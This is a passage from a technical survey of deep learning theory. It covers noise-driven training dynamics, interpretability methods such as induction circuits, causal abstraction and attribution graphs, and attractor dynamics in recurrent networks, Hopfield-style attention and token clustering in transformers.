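Liu Ziyin's work offers a different account of which solutions gradient descent tends to reach. *Liu Ziyin's Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro wrote of the papers, presents training as a noisy process with finite step sizes, in networks with many symmetries. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same, such as doubling u and halving v. Noise can make training favor some of these equal-loss settings over others.

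The two-weight network shows how. With very small steps, training never changes u² − v². With a finite learning rate η, one update subtracts ηgv from u and ηgu from v, where g is the error signal from the current batch. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − v²)

If the data are consistent, g goes to zero and the imbalance persists. If the labels are noisy and the batches are random, g keeps fluctuating and the imbalance shrinks toward zero. With η = 0.01 and g around 1, about 37% of it is left after 10,000 updates. Realistic noise therefore gradually erases this trace of the network's starting weights, which the continuous-time equations preserve forever.

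Noise has the largest effect where the loss is steep. In a bowl with curvature h, trained with learning rate η, the variance of the weights around the minimum is 2/(2 − ηh) times the small-step estimate. This factor is 2 when ηh is 1 and 10 when ηh is 1.8, and it grows without bound as ηh approaches 2, the edge of stability.

On this view, new structure appears when training breaks a symmetry, for example when two identical neurons start to differ. Noise can also prevent this because, according to the overview, the noise vanishes or lines up at some saddles in a way that can keep gradient descent there. A plateau that would end under smooth equations might then last indefinitely.

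Liu Ziyin's account conflicts with the Bayesian one over flat minima. At equal loss, the free-energy formula always favours the phase with the larger volume of good settings. The overview describes a solvable model from 2026 in which gradient descent has no general bias towards flat minima and instead moves towards places where the gradient fluctuates least. Those places are often flat, but they can be sharp when some labels are much noisier than others.

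## How well do circuit diagrams explain a trained network?

Theories of training describe how a network changes, but most do not explain what the trained network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that computation from the trained network. Simon and colleagues expect it to become the biology of deep learning, with their own programme as the physics.

Mechanistic interpretability usually explains a network by finding a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits such an explanation into what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. In a network that recognises rectangles, some neurons might detect edges, others might detect right angles, and a last one might fire when there are four right angles. Calling these neurons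 a circuit means claiming that they run this algorithm and that the rest of the network hardly matters for recognising rectangles.

### The induction head

After "Mrs Dalloway" appears once in its input, a language model can predict "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs", even if the name was never in its training data. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described a circuit that does this using two attention heads in different layers.

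Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for any token. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at B then records "preceded by A" as well as "B", and the vector at C records "preceded by B". In the later layer, the induction head at the final A forms a query that matches "preceded by A". If the matching position scores 6 and the other three score 0, softmax gives the match a share of

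e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3) = 0.99

The value at that position encodes B's identity, so the head copies B into the final A's vector and raises B's odds of being the next token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a score of 6 would give the match only 29% of the attention, because there are 999 other positions. A score of 12 would bring it back to 99%.

The two heads have to be in different layers because all the heads in a layer read the same vectors, so an induction head can't use a label written by another head in its own layer. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed during training, previous-token heads appeared one stage before induction heads, which fits this dependence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyses an induction circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 Small.

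A and B can be any tokens, so the circuit carries out a rule with variables, like "repeat the number".

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

A researcher who suspects that a network runs a particular algorithm needs a way to test it. Finding the right information in the activations isn't enough, because the network may not use it. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which someone can set any variable by hand and see what follows. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

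translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

for every change in an agreed set. The translation turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had for a different input. Suppose the algorithm is the school method of addition. For 48 + 37, the last digits sum to 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. The tens are 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 85. For 21 + 34, the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on 48 + 37 with the carry from 21 + 34, the tens are 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, and the answer is 75.

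The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They record the activations that supposedly hold the carry while the network adds 21 and 34, and paste them in while it adds 48 and 37. An output of 75 matches the algorithm's. An output of 85 would suggest that the network doesn't get the carry from these activations, and an output of 55 would suggest that the swap transferred the whole sum from the first addition. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

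Networks often don't represent each variable in a separate group of neurons. One network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both didn't. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers found no group of neurons that stood for "the first pair matches", but they found a variable that did after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the rotation.

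### Attribution graphs

Distributed alignment search tests whether a network implements an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed. Attribution graphs instead start from a prompt and trace which features led to the model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

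The first step is to build a replacement model by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the original model's feedforward layers. Its features are rarely active and easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

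For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. When studying a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which make up the difference between the real feedforward outputs and the imitated ones. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

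With those parts fixed, the features' direct effects on one another add up. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Then they group related features by hand.

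For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also had a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026), which automates grouping and describing features, cites very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B.

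Graphs can also reveal unexpected algorithms. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining several paths, rather than by the method taught in school. One path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, while others estimated the sum at around 92. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model's high-confidence output was 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

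Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues present one graph for the 18-layer model as representative. In it, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

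The graphs predict the effects of interventions to some extent. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers perturbed both the real model and the corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

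Graphs that hold attention patterns fixed also can't explain how those patterns arise. In the induction circuit, the key step is that the final A attends to B, the token after the first A. A graph with fixed attention could show information about B moving to the final position, but not why the head attended to B. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* identifies the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token, using a single forward pass and no replacement model.

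### Several perfect circuits in one network

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. A small network shows how this can happen. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of them is 1. Two different formulas compute it:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

Two different formulas can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The first checks whether either input exceeds the other. The second checks whether at least one input is on, then cancels the result if both are. Suppose a network computes both formulas, averages their results and outputs "true" if the average is above 0.25. If either half is deleted, the average is 0.5 when the correct output is "true" and 0 when it is "false", so the network makes no mistakes. Each half is a perfect circuit by the usual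 standard, but anyone who found only one would misdescribe the network.

Méloux and colleagues counted such alternatives in a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations, or ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fit the activations. They also tried to map two candidate algorithms onto the network. Both algorithms had mappings that passed the interchange test perfectly, 159 in total.

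The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

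Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control the network, several may serve equally well, provided they make the same predictions. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The two circuits in the XOR example don't meet this condition, because they predict different results when the neuron for a − b is disabled. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't settle which explanation to use in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either.

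### When the translation does the work

Another problem is that causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations capable of producing each possible output.

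A sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The network then passes the test regardless of the method it uses.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations for language models that had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear translation, even models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. With a rotation, accuracy approached that level only after the model had been trained. However, the flexible translation failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the sentences used to fit it.

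Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, a network that passes under some complicated translation does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation shows how to control the network. But the algorithm may still be a poor explanation, because a good one should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the general rule "same or different", the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. A translation that doesn't fit how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions.

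*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear translations can mislead. Suppose that one neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that no later part of the network reads it. A second neuron makes the verb plural if its activation is above 0. Its activation is −0.8 for both subjects because both are singular. The activations are therefore (−1, −0.8) for "man" and (1, −0.8) for "woman".

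Now suppose the translation treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable. The sum of the two activations is −1.8 for "man" and 0.2 for "woman". To give "man" the sum from "woman", the swap adds 1 to each activation. The result is (0, 0.2), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (0, −1.8), and the verb stays singular. The network now seems to make verbs agree with the subject's gender, which it never does in normal use.

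They found such a feature for gender and verbs in a real language model with a billion parameters, and another for carrying in Llama 3.1 8B. A benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable in that model, but rotations had failed to find it. A slightly more flexible linear translation found it, and the translation also worked on additions that weren't used to fit it. The translation had combined a direction that separates sums with and without a carry with an unrelated direction that shifts answers by 10. When the researchers deleted the plane containing both directions, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

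The model may still use the plane despite the small drop, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. But its accuracy collapsed when Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons that add using circles. That collapse is much better evidence of how Llama adds than a successful swap of the carry, because the model depends on those neurons and does not appear to depend on the plane.

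### From one token to many

An attribution graph explains one output token for one prompt. Explaining a 1,000-token reply would require 1,000 graphs, each with its own error terms and attention patterns. Finding connections that hold across many prompts could help, as could following a computation through a long text.

Ameisen and colleagues made some progress toward a diagram that covers more than one prompt. The weights between features in the replacement model are partly the same for every prompt, so in principle they give a general wiring diagram. Many of the largest weights were meaningless because they connect features that are never active together. When the researchers considered only features active in two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense, and the diagram covered 10,000 sums instead of one.

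The best-known example of a computation spanning several tokens is from rhyming poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

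This plan lasts for a whole line of verse, but its features were active only at the line break, and the same intervention at any other token had no effect. Later tokens must therefore get the information by attending back to the line break, whose keys and values remain in the cache. This is closer to reading from memory than to the sustained activity in the mouse's brain during its one-second wait.

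*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) studies a model's reasoning, which involves much longer stretches of text. This length creates a problem that more graphs won't solve, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

Suppose an idealised induction head alone chooses each token. It attends equally to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies one of them at random. After A B C A, it produces B, C, A and so on in a loop. Now suppose someone replaces one C with X and restarts the loop at A. When the head next reaches B, it can copy either C or X. The odds are even if only one earlier B is followed by C, but 10 to 1 in favour of C if ten are. The loop therefore becomes harder to break the longer it lasts, even though the circuit stays the same. Predicting whether the loop will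 recover requires an equation for how the circuit and the growing text affect each other.

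## Which equations describe a state that persists while a network runs?

Dynamical systems theory studies loops of this kind, in which each step starts from the result of the previous one. A state that the update rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point. It is an attractor if all nearby states move towards it, and the states that converge to it form its basin.

### One neuron with a memory

A single neuron can hold a state after the cause of that state has gone. Suppose it receives an outside input u together with twice its own previous activation:

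x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u)

When u is 0, three activations stay the same from one step to the next: 0, 0.958 and −0.958. Their stability depends on the slope of the rule, which is the factor by which one step multiplies a small disturbance. The slope is 2 at 0, so disturbances there grow, and about 0.17 at ±0.958, so disturbances there shrink by about five-sixths at each step. A neuron pushed from 0.958 down to 0.5 returns through 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, but one pushed to −0.1 enters the other basin and settles at −0.958.

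This memory comes from positive feedback, which Khona and Fiete describe as the general principle behind attractors in neural circuits. With a feedback weight of 1 instead of 2, the only fixed point is 0, and every activation decays to it. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation.

Changing the input can also cause a bifurcation. As u falls below 0, the upper attractor and the unstable fixed point move towards each other until they meet and vanish at x = 0.707 and u = −0.533, where the slope is 1. A neuron in the upper state therefore stays there under any constant input above −0.533 and drops to the lower state under any constant input below it. It then stays in the lower state when u returns to 0, and switches back up only when u rises above 0.533. Between these two thresholds, the neuron's state depends on its history, which is called hysteresis.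 At u = −0.4, for example, a neuron that started high rests at 0.87, and one that started low rests at −0.98. With hysteresis, the neuron meets all three conditions for sustained organisation.

The duration of the input also matters. At u = −0.6 the activation falls quickly, then slows down around 0.7, where the fixed points used to be. The neuron climbs back to 0.958 if the input stops after 11 steps, but switches if it stops after 12. At u = −0.54 the fall to zero takes about 40 steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls the slow region a "ghost" of the lost fixed point and cites work that attributes some sudden learning in recurrent networks to the same effect.

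### Finding fixed points in trained networks

Nobody can solve for the fixed points of a network with hundreds of neurons by hand. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the standard search method to Sussillo and Barak. It uses gradient descent on the network's state, with the weights held fixed, to minimise

q(h) = |F(h) − h|²

where h is the vector of activations and F is the update rule under a constant input, often zero. Where q is close to zero, the state hardly moves. The researcher then replaces the rule near each such point with a linear one. Along each of its characteristic directions, one step multiplies a disturbance by a number λ, so the disturbance falls to 37% of its size after 1/|ln λ| steps. That is about 9 steps for λ = 0.9 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

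Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve. Positive words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it, so the state's position on the curve is a running total of the evidence.

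The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has around 175 words, so by the end the slowest direction retains about 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two retain about 17%. The linear rule also predicted the network's next state with little error. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in four kinds of recurrent network and three datasets. Simple models that count words also do well on this task, so it may be unusually easy to solve with a running total.

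Describing networks by their fixed points is useful partly because it leaves out details that vary between networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares many networks trained on the same tasks, such as storing three bits. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, the weights of these networks differ widely, but the arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them are the same.

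The linear step also has theoretical support. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a system behaves qualitatively like its linear version near a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning one with no λ of size exactly 1. The theorem doesn't cover a perfect memory, which needs such a λ.

Fixed points are harder to interpret when the input keeps changing, and the theory of input-driven systems is much weaker. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier whose memory changes at every step. Each change moves the fixed point, and the network's state follows one step behind. The largest λ at these fixed points had a median size of 0.15, so small disturbances die out. But an untrained network had a median of 0.05, so the architecture produces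 this recovery even without training. Khona and Fiete warn about this false positive.

### Remembering a continuous quantity

A curve of fixed points can store a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a direction or a running total. Theorists call it a continuous attractor. A standard example has two neurons that inhibit each other with strength w:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − wx₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − wx₁)

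When w is exactly 1, any two non-negative activations that add up to 1 stay where they are, so the pair can hold (0.7, 0.3) or (0.2, 0.8) forever. While both neurons are active, the difference between them changes at the rate

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (w − 1)(x₁ − x₂)

If w is 0.99, the stored difference of 0.4 in the first case shrinks to 0.36 after 10 units of time and 0.15 after 100. If w is 1.01, the difference grows until one neuron silences the other. Any error in w destroys the continuous attractor, and real synapses fluctuate constantly, so a continuous attractor seems unable to serve as a model of the brain.

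Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), show that much of the memory survives. In both cases above, the activations still move quickly to a curve close to the original one and then drift slowly along it. A theorem guarantees this for small changes to the equations, provided that the original attractor pulls in states from every side much faster than they move along it. The average memory error after time t is then at most

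t × (fastest drift along the curve)

A drift of 0.001 per step gives an error of at most 0.1 after 100 steps. Conversely, if a network has a slow curve of this kind, a change to its equations no larger than the fastest drift would turn the curve into a perfect continuous attractor.

Ságodi and colleagues then trained recurrent networks to track or remember an angle for 256 steps. Every successful network they examined had a ring of states along which activity changed slowly, usually with alternating stable and unstable points. Networks that performed equally well over 256 steps could perform very differently later, because each remembered angle drifts to a stable point. With ten evenly spaced stable points and equal basins, the final error can reach 18°. The training included random noise in the activations, which favours attracting solutions, and the theory doesn't rule out other ways of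 storing an angle.

Some networks drift less than others. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum drift speeds of only about 0.001 to 0.0001 in networks with divisive normalisation, which scales each neuron's activity by the activity of the others. A claim that a state persists therefore needs a timescale, because a network without perfect memory may still hold a value long enough for any task it is used for.

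### Attention as one step of recall

The best-known attractor model is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Each neuron is either 1 or −1, and the connection J between any two neurons has the same strength in both directions. Hopfield gave each state s an energy:

E = −½ × (sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs i, j)

The neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total input. Every flip lowers the energy, and the number of states is finite, so the network must eventually stop changing. To store a pattern, one strengthens the connections between neurons that have the same value in it and weakens the rest, which usually makes the pattern a local minimum of the energy. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) stored 18 random patterns in 400 neurons and flipped 28% of one pattern, and the network restored it completely. Such networks can hold about 0.138 random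 patterns per neuron before recall breaks down.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with continuous states and a much larger capacity. For stored patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, the energy of a state x is, up to a constant,

E = ½|x|² − (1/β) × ln(exp(βp₁·x) + exp(βp₂·x) + …)

and the update that lowers it is

new x = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where the weights w are softmax(βp₁·x, βp₂·x, …)

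This is the attention formula, with the state as the query, the stored patterns as the keys, and β as the factor that scales the attention scores.

With two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), β = 4 and a starting state of (0.8, 0.4), the scores are 3.2 and 1.6. The weights are therefore 83% and 17%, and the new state is (0.83, 0.17). Further updates give (0.93, 0.07) and eventually (0.98, 0.02). If m is the state's first number minus its second, each update replaces m with tanh(2m), as in the single neuron with no input. When β is 2 or less, the two patterns no longer have separate attractors, and every state moves to their average, (0.5, 0.5).

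With more patterns, a group of similar ones can share a fixed point near their average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. They prove that a single update gets very close to the fixed point if the patterns are well separated. In trained transformers, they find that heads in early layers mostly average over all patterns, while those in later layers average over subsets.

The equivalence is exact, but it describes only a single act of retrieval. Dehghani points out that transformers usually compute values separately from keys, so the output does not necessarily lower this energy. The Hopfield model also omits residual connections and feedforward layers, and a transformer applies a series of different layers instead of repeating one update until it converges. The result therefore does not provide an energy that decreases as a model generates text, or a reason to expect the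 text to converge.

For some tasks, updating until the state settles would make the estimate worse. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained small transformers to recover a vector from a noisy copy, given other clean examples in the context. The trained attention layer took one step down a Hopfield-like energy, and for some of the tasks the result of that step is provably the best possible estimate. In the example with two patterns, suppose that (0.8, 0.4) is a noisy copy of one of them, both are equally likely, and the noise has a variance of 0.25 in each direction. Bayes' rule then gives the first pattern a probability of 83%, exactly its weight after one update. Further updates raise the weight to 98% without any new evidence. They would also raise it to 98% for a copy that was only barely closer to the first pattern, so the final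 state no longer reflects how strong the evidence was.

*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) reports that applying trained attention repeatedly until it converged cut retrieval accuracy to near chance. Unlike a Hopfield network, which retrieves a stored pattern by converging to an attractor, attention can work by stopping well before it reaches one.

### Tokens that gather with depth

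A transformer does apply attention many times, once in every layer, and each application moves the tokens that later layers will attend to. A line of mathematical work treats the tokens as particles that attract one another, with depth as time. In the simplest version, each token is a point on a circle at angle ψ and moves according to

dψᵢ/dt = Σⱼ exp(β cos(ψⱼ − ψᵢ)) sin(ψⱼ − ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(ψⱼ − ψᵢ))

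The sine pulls token i towards token j, and the exponential, which comes from softmax, makes the pull stronger between nearby tokens. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) shows that in simple cases like this, all the tokens eventually gather at one point.

They can take an extremely long time to do so. For two equally large clusters separated by an angle θ, the formula gives each cluster a speed of

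sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ)))

When the clusters are at right angles, this is 0.27 for β = 1 but only 0.000045 for β = 10, because each token then gives nearly all of its attention to its own cluster. In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) prove that tokens can stay near an arrangement of several clusters for an exponentially long time before they merge. They also found that, over longer times, the model's energy changes in steps, with long pauses between sudden mergers, much like the saddle-to-saddle pattern in training.

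In a language model, tokens can't attend to later ones, but *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that they still eventually form a single cluster. But in one simulation, 200 evenly spread tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and these had hardly moved by time 500. The paper also identifies tokens that stay nearly still for long periods, and proves that each of the others ends up close to one of them.

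The models behind these theorems are far simpler than a real transformer. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) leaves out the feedforward layers and uses each token's vector directly as its query, key and value. It also treats depth as continuous and unbounded, whereas GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. But the paper cites experiments in which BERT, an early transformer, showed qualitatively similar clustering. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) adds that the choice of normalisation changes how fast tokens cluster.

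Farid tested the prediction on GPT-2 by scaling every token's vector to length 1 and measuring the length of their average. This length is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are spread out evenly. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the tokens no longer gathered steadily from layer to layer. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a simplified model with trainable feedforward layers, attention first pulls the tokens together, and the trained layers later move them out of the cluster. The analysis assumes that training has found the best possible weights, and it doesn't model gradient descent.

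Clustering also happens across layers, so a metastable arrangement could last through all the layers of one forward pass without affecting what the model carries over to the next token.

### Where a transformer keeps its state

Between tokens, a transformer keeps its state in the text and the KV cache. For every token, Llama 3 70B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each of 8 groups of heads in each of 80 layers. That is 163,840 numbers per token, or about 164 million after 1,000 tokens. A recurrent network overwrites its state at each step, so the state stays the same size however many tokens the network processes.

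State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler rule. In the basic form, each layer updates its state h from the input x by

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)

If A multiplies one component of h by 0.99 at each step, that component loses half of what it holds after 69 tokens. If two copies of the layer have different pasts but then receive the same inputs, the difference between them fades at the same rate. The single neuron with feedback can keep such a difference forever, because the nonlinearity of tanh gives it two attractors. Newer state-space models such as Mamba compute the factors from the current token, so a factor can stay close to 1 until an important token arrives. But as long as the factors stay below some fixed limit under 1, the layer still has no separate attractors to preserve a difference between two histories.

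These memories respond differently to a small error. The neuron with feedback corrects it within a few steps. In a state-space layer, the error fades, along with the information stored in the same direction. A transformer's cache persists and depends on history, but it has no built-in recovery, so an altered key or value stays altered for as long as it remains in the cache.

Recovery could still come from the larger loop in which the model's output is fed back as input. Farid treats the whole context as the state of that loop. Because the context grows with every token, the system never returns to an earlier state. Even a model that repeats one sentence endlessly has reached an attractor only in the sense that its recent tokens recur. Only measurements on real models can show whether anything more stable than the text persists.

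### Conceptors, a logic for patterns of activity

A finite automaton has named states that can be combined using logic. A dynamical system has regions of activation space instead, and *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) proposed a way to do logic with those regions.

Jaeger's main example is a recurrent network with 100 neurons and random connections. When a signal such as a sine wave drives the network, its states fill a characteristic region. The correlation matrix R describes this region as an ellipsoid, with a size σ along each axis. The conceptor for the signal is the matrix

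C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α, the aperture, sets how much C lets through. Along each axis, C multiplies activity by σ/(σ + α⁻²). If α is 10, this is 0.99 for an axis of size 1 but only 0.01 for an axis of size 0.0001. The conceptor thus passes activity in the directions that the signal uses and suppresses the rest.

Jaeger drove the network with four signals and then adjusted its weights W so that it could continue each one without input. Left to itself, a network loaded with several patterns behaves unpredictably. Adding a conceptor to the update selects one of them:

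x(n+1) = C tanh(Wx(n))

With the matching conceptor, the network reproduced each of the four signals with a mean squared error of 0.004 or less, even though two were sine waves of nearly the same frequency and the other two were slight variations on one pattern.

Conceptors also support NOT, AND and OR. If two conceptors share the same axes, and let through fractions c and b along one of them, then

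NOT c = 1 − c
c AND b = 1 / (1/c + 1/b − 1)
c OR b = NOT (NOT c AND NOT b)

For fractions of 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.20 and OR gives 0.90. When every fraction is 0 or 1, the results match ordinary logic, provided AND is defined as 0 whenever either fraction is 0. For fractions between 0 and 1, some familiar laws of logic fail. For example, when c = 0.9, "c AND NOT c" is about 0.10 instead of 0, and "c AND c" is 0.82 instead of 0.9.

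These operations help a network store new patterns. If A and B are the conceptors of two patterns already in the network, NOT (A OR B) picks out the directions that neither pattern uses much. Jaeger's method stores the next pattern in those directions, so that learning it does not overwrite the others.

A conceptor doesn't capture the order of the network's states, because R is an average over all the states that a signal produces. That order has to come from W. In the basic scheme, the pattern lasts only because someone outside the network keeps the right conceptor in the loop. Jaeger also describes a version in which the conceptor forms by itself when the network receives a short cue, so that the network recalls the pattern from its content, as a Hopfield network does.

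## Do language models keep a steady internal state over long texts?

A language model can stay on one subject and in one tone for thousands of words. An attractor in its activations would explain this, but so would the text itself. A model trained to continue documents will follow ten formal paragraphs with another formal one, because most formal documents stay formal.

Observing a model run normally can't distinguish the two explanations, because the text and the weights together determine every internal vector. Distinguishing them requires an experiment, such as disturbing one copy of a model and then giving the text it wrote to an undisturbed copy. If both copies continue in the same way, the text was enough to carry the effect of the disturbance.

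### Recovery from layer to layer

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for attractors within a single forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 passages, before every attention and feedforward step, and found the two directions in which it varied most. The stream followed a similar curved path for every passage when projected onto those two directions.

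They then "teleported" the stream by replacing its vector at a chosen layer with a point from a grid in this plane, and followed it through the next 12 steps. The stream tended to return towards its normal path after jumps at layers 7, 15 and 23. It often ended far away after jumps at layer 0, and it recovered even less well after jumps at layer 31, where almost no steps remain. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that such jumps may not resemble the subtler changes that could occur in a model.

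*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the stream and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1 over later layers, but this can happen even if the model doesn't correct the disturbance. Suppose the normal stream is (1, 0) and the disturbed one is (1, 1), with a similarity of 0.71. If later layers add (9, 0) to both, the similarity rises to 0.995, although the error is as large as before. Real streams also grow with depth, as Fernando and Guitchounts found. The component along the added vector decayed too, which is better evidence of correction if its absolute size shrank.

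Even if a disturbance really does shrink, an attractor need not be the cause, because attention can copy lost information back from other tokens. The architecture may also pull vectors together without any training, as happened in Farid's GPT-2 with random weights. Disturbing every position at once would rule out copying, and repeating the test with random weights would measure how much of the shrinkage comes from the architecture. This kind of recovery ends with the forward pass, so it can't keep a model on topic for a page.

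### Returning to the question while under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models recover from a disturbance as they generate successive tokens. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. At every generated token, they added a dictionary direction for an unrelated topic, strong enough to lower the score of the first attempt to about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and marked where a model openly started again.

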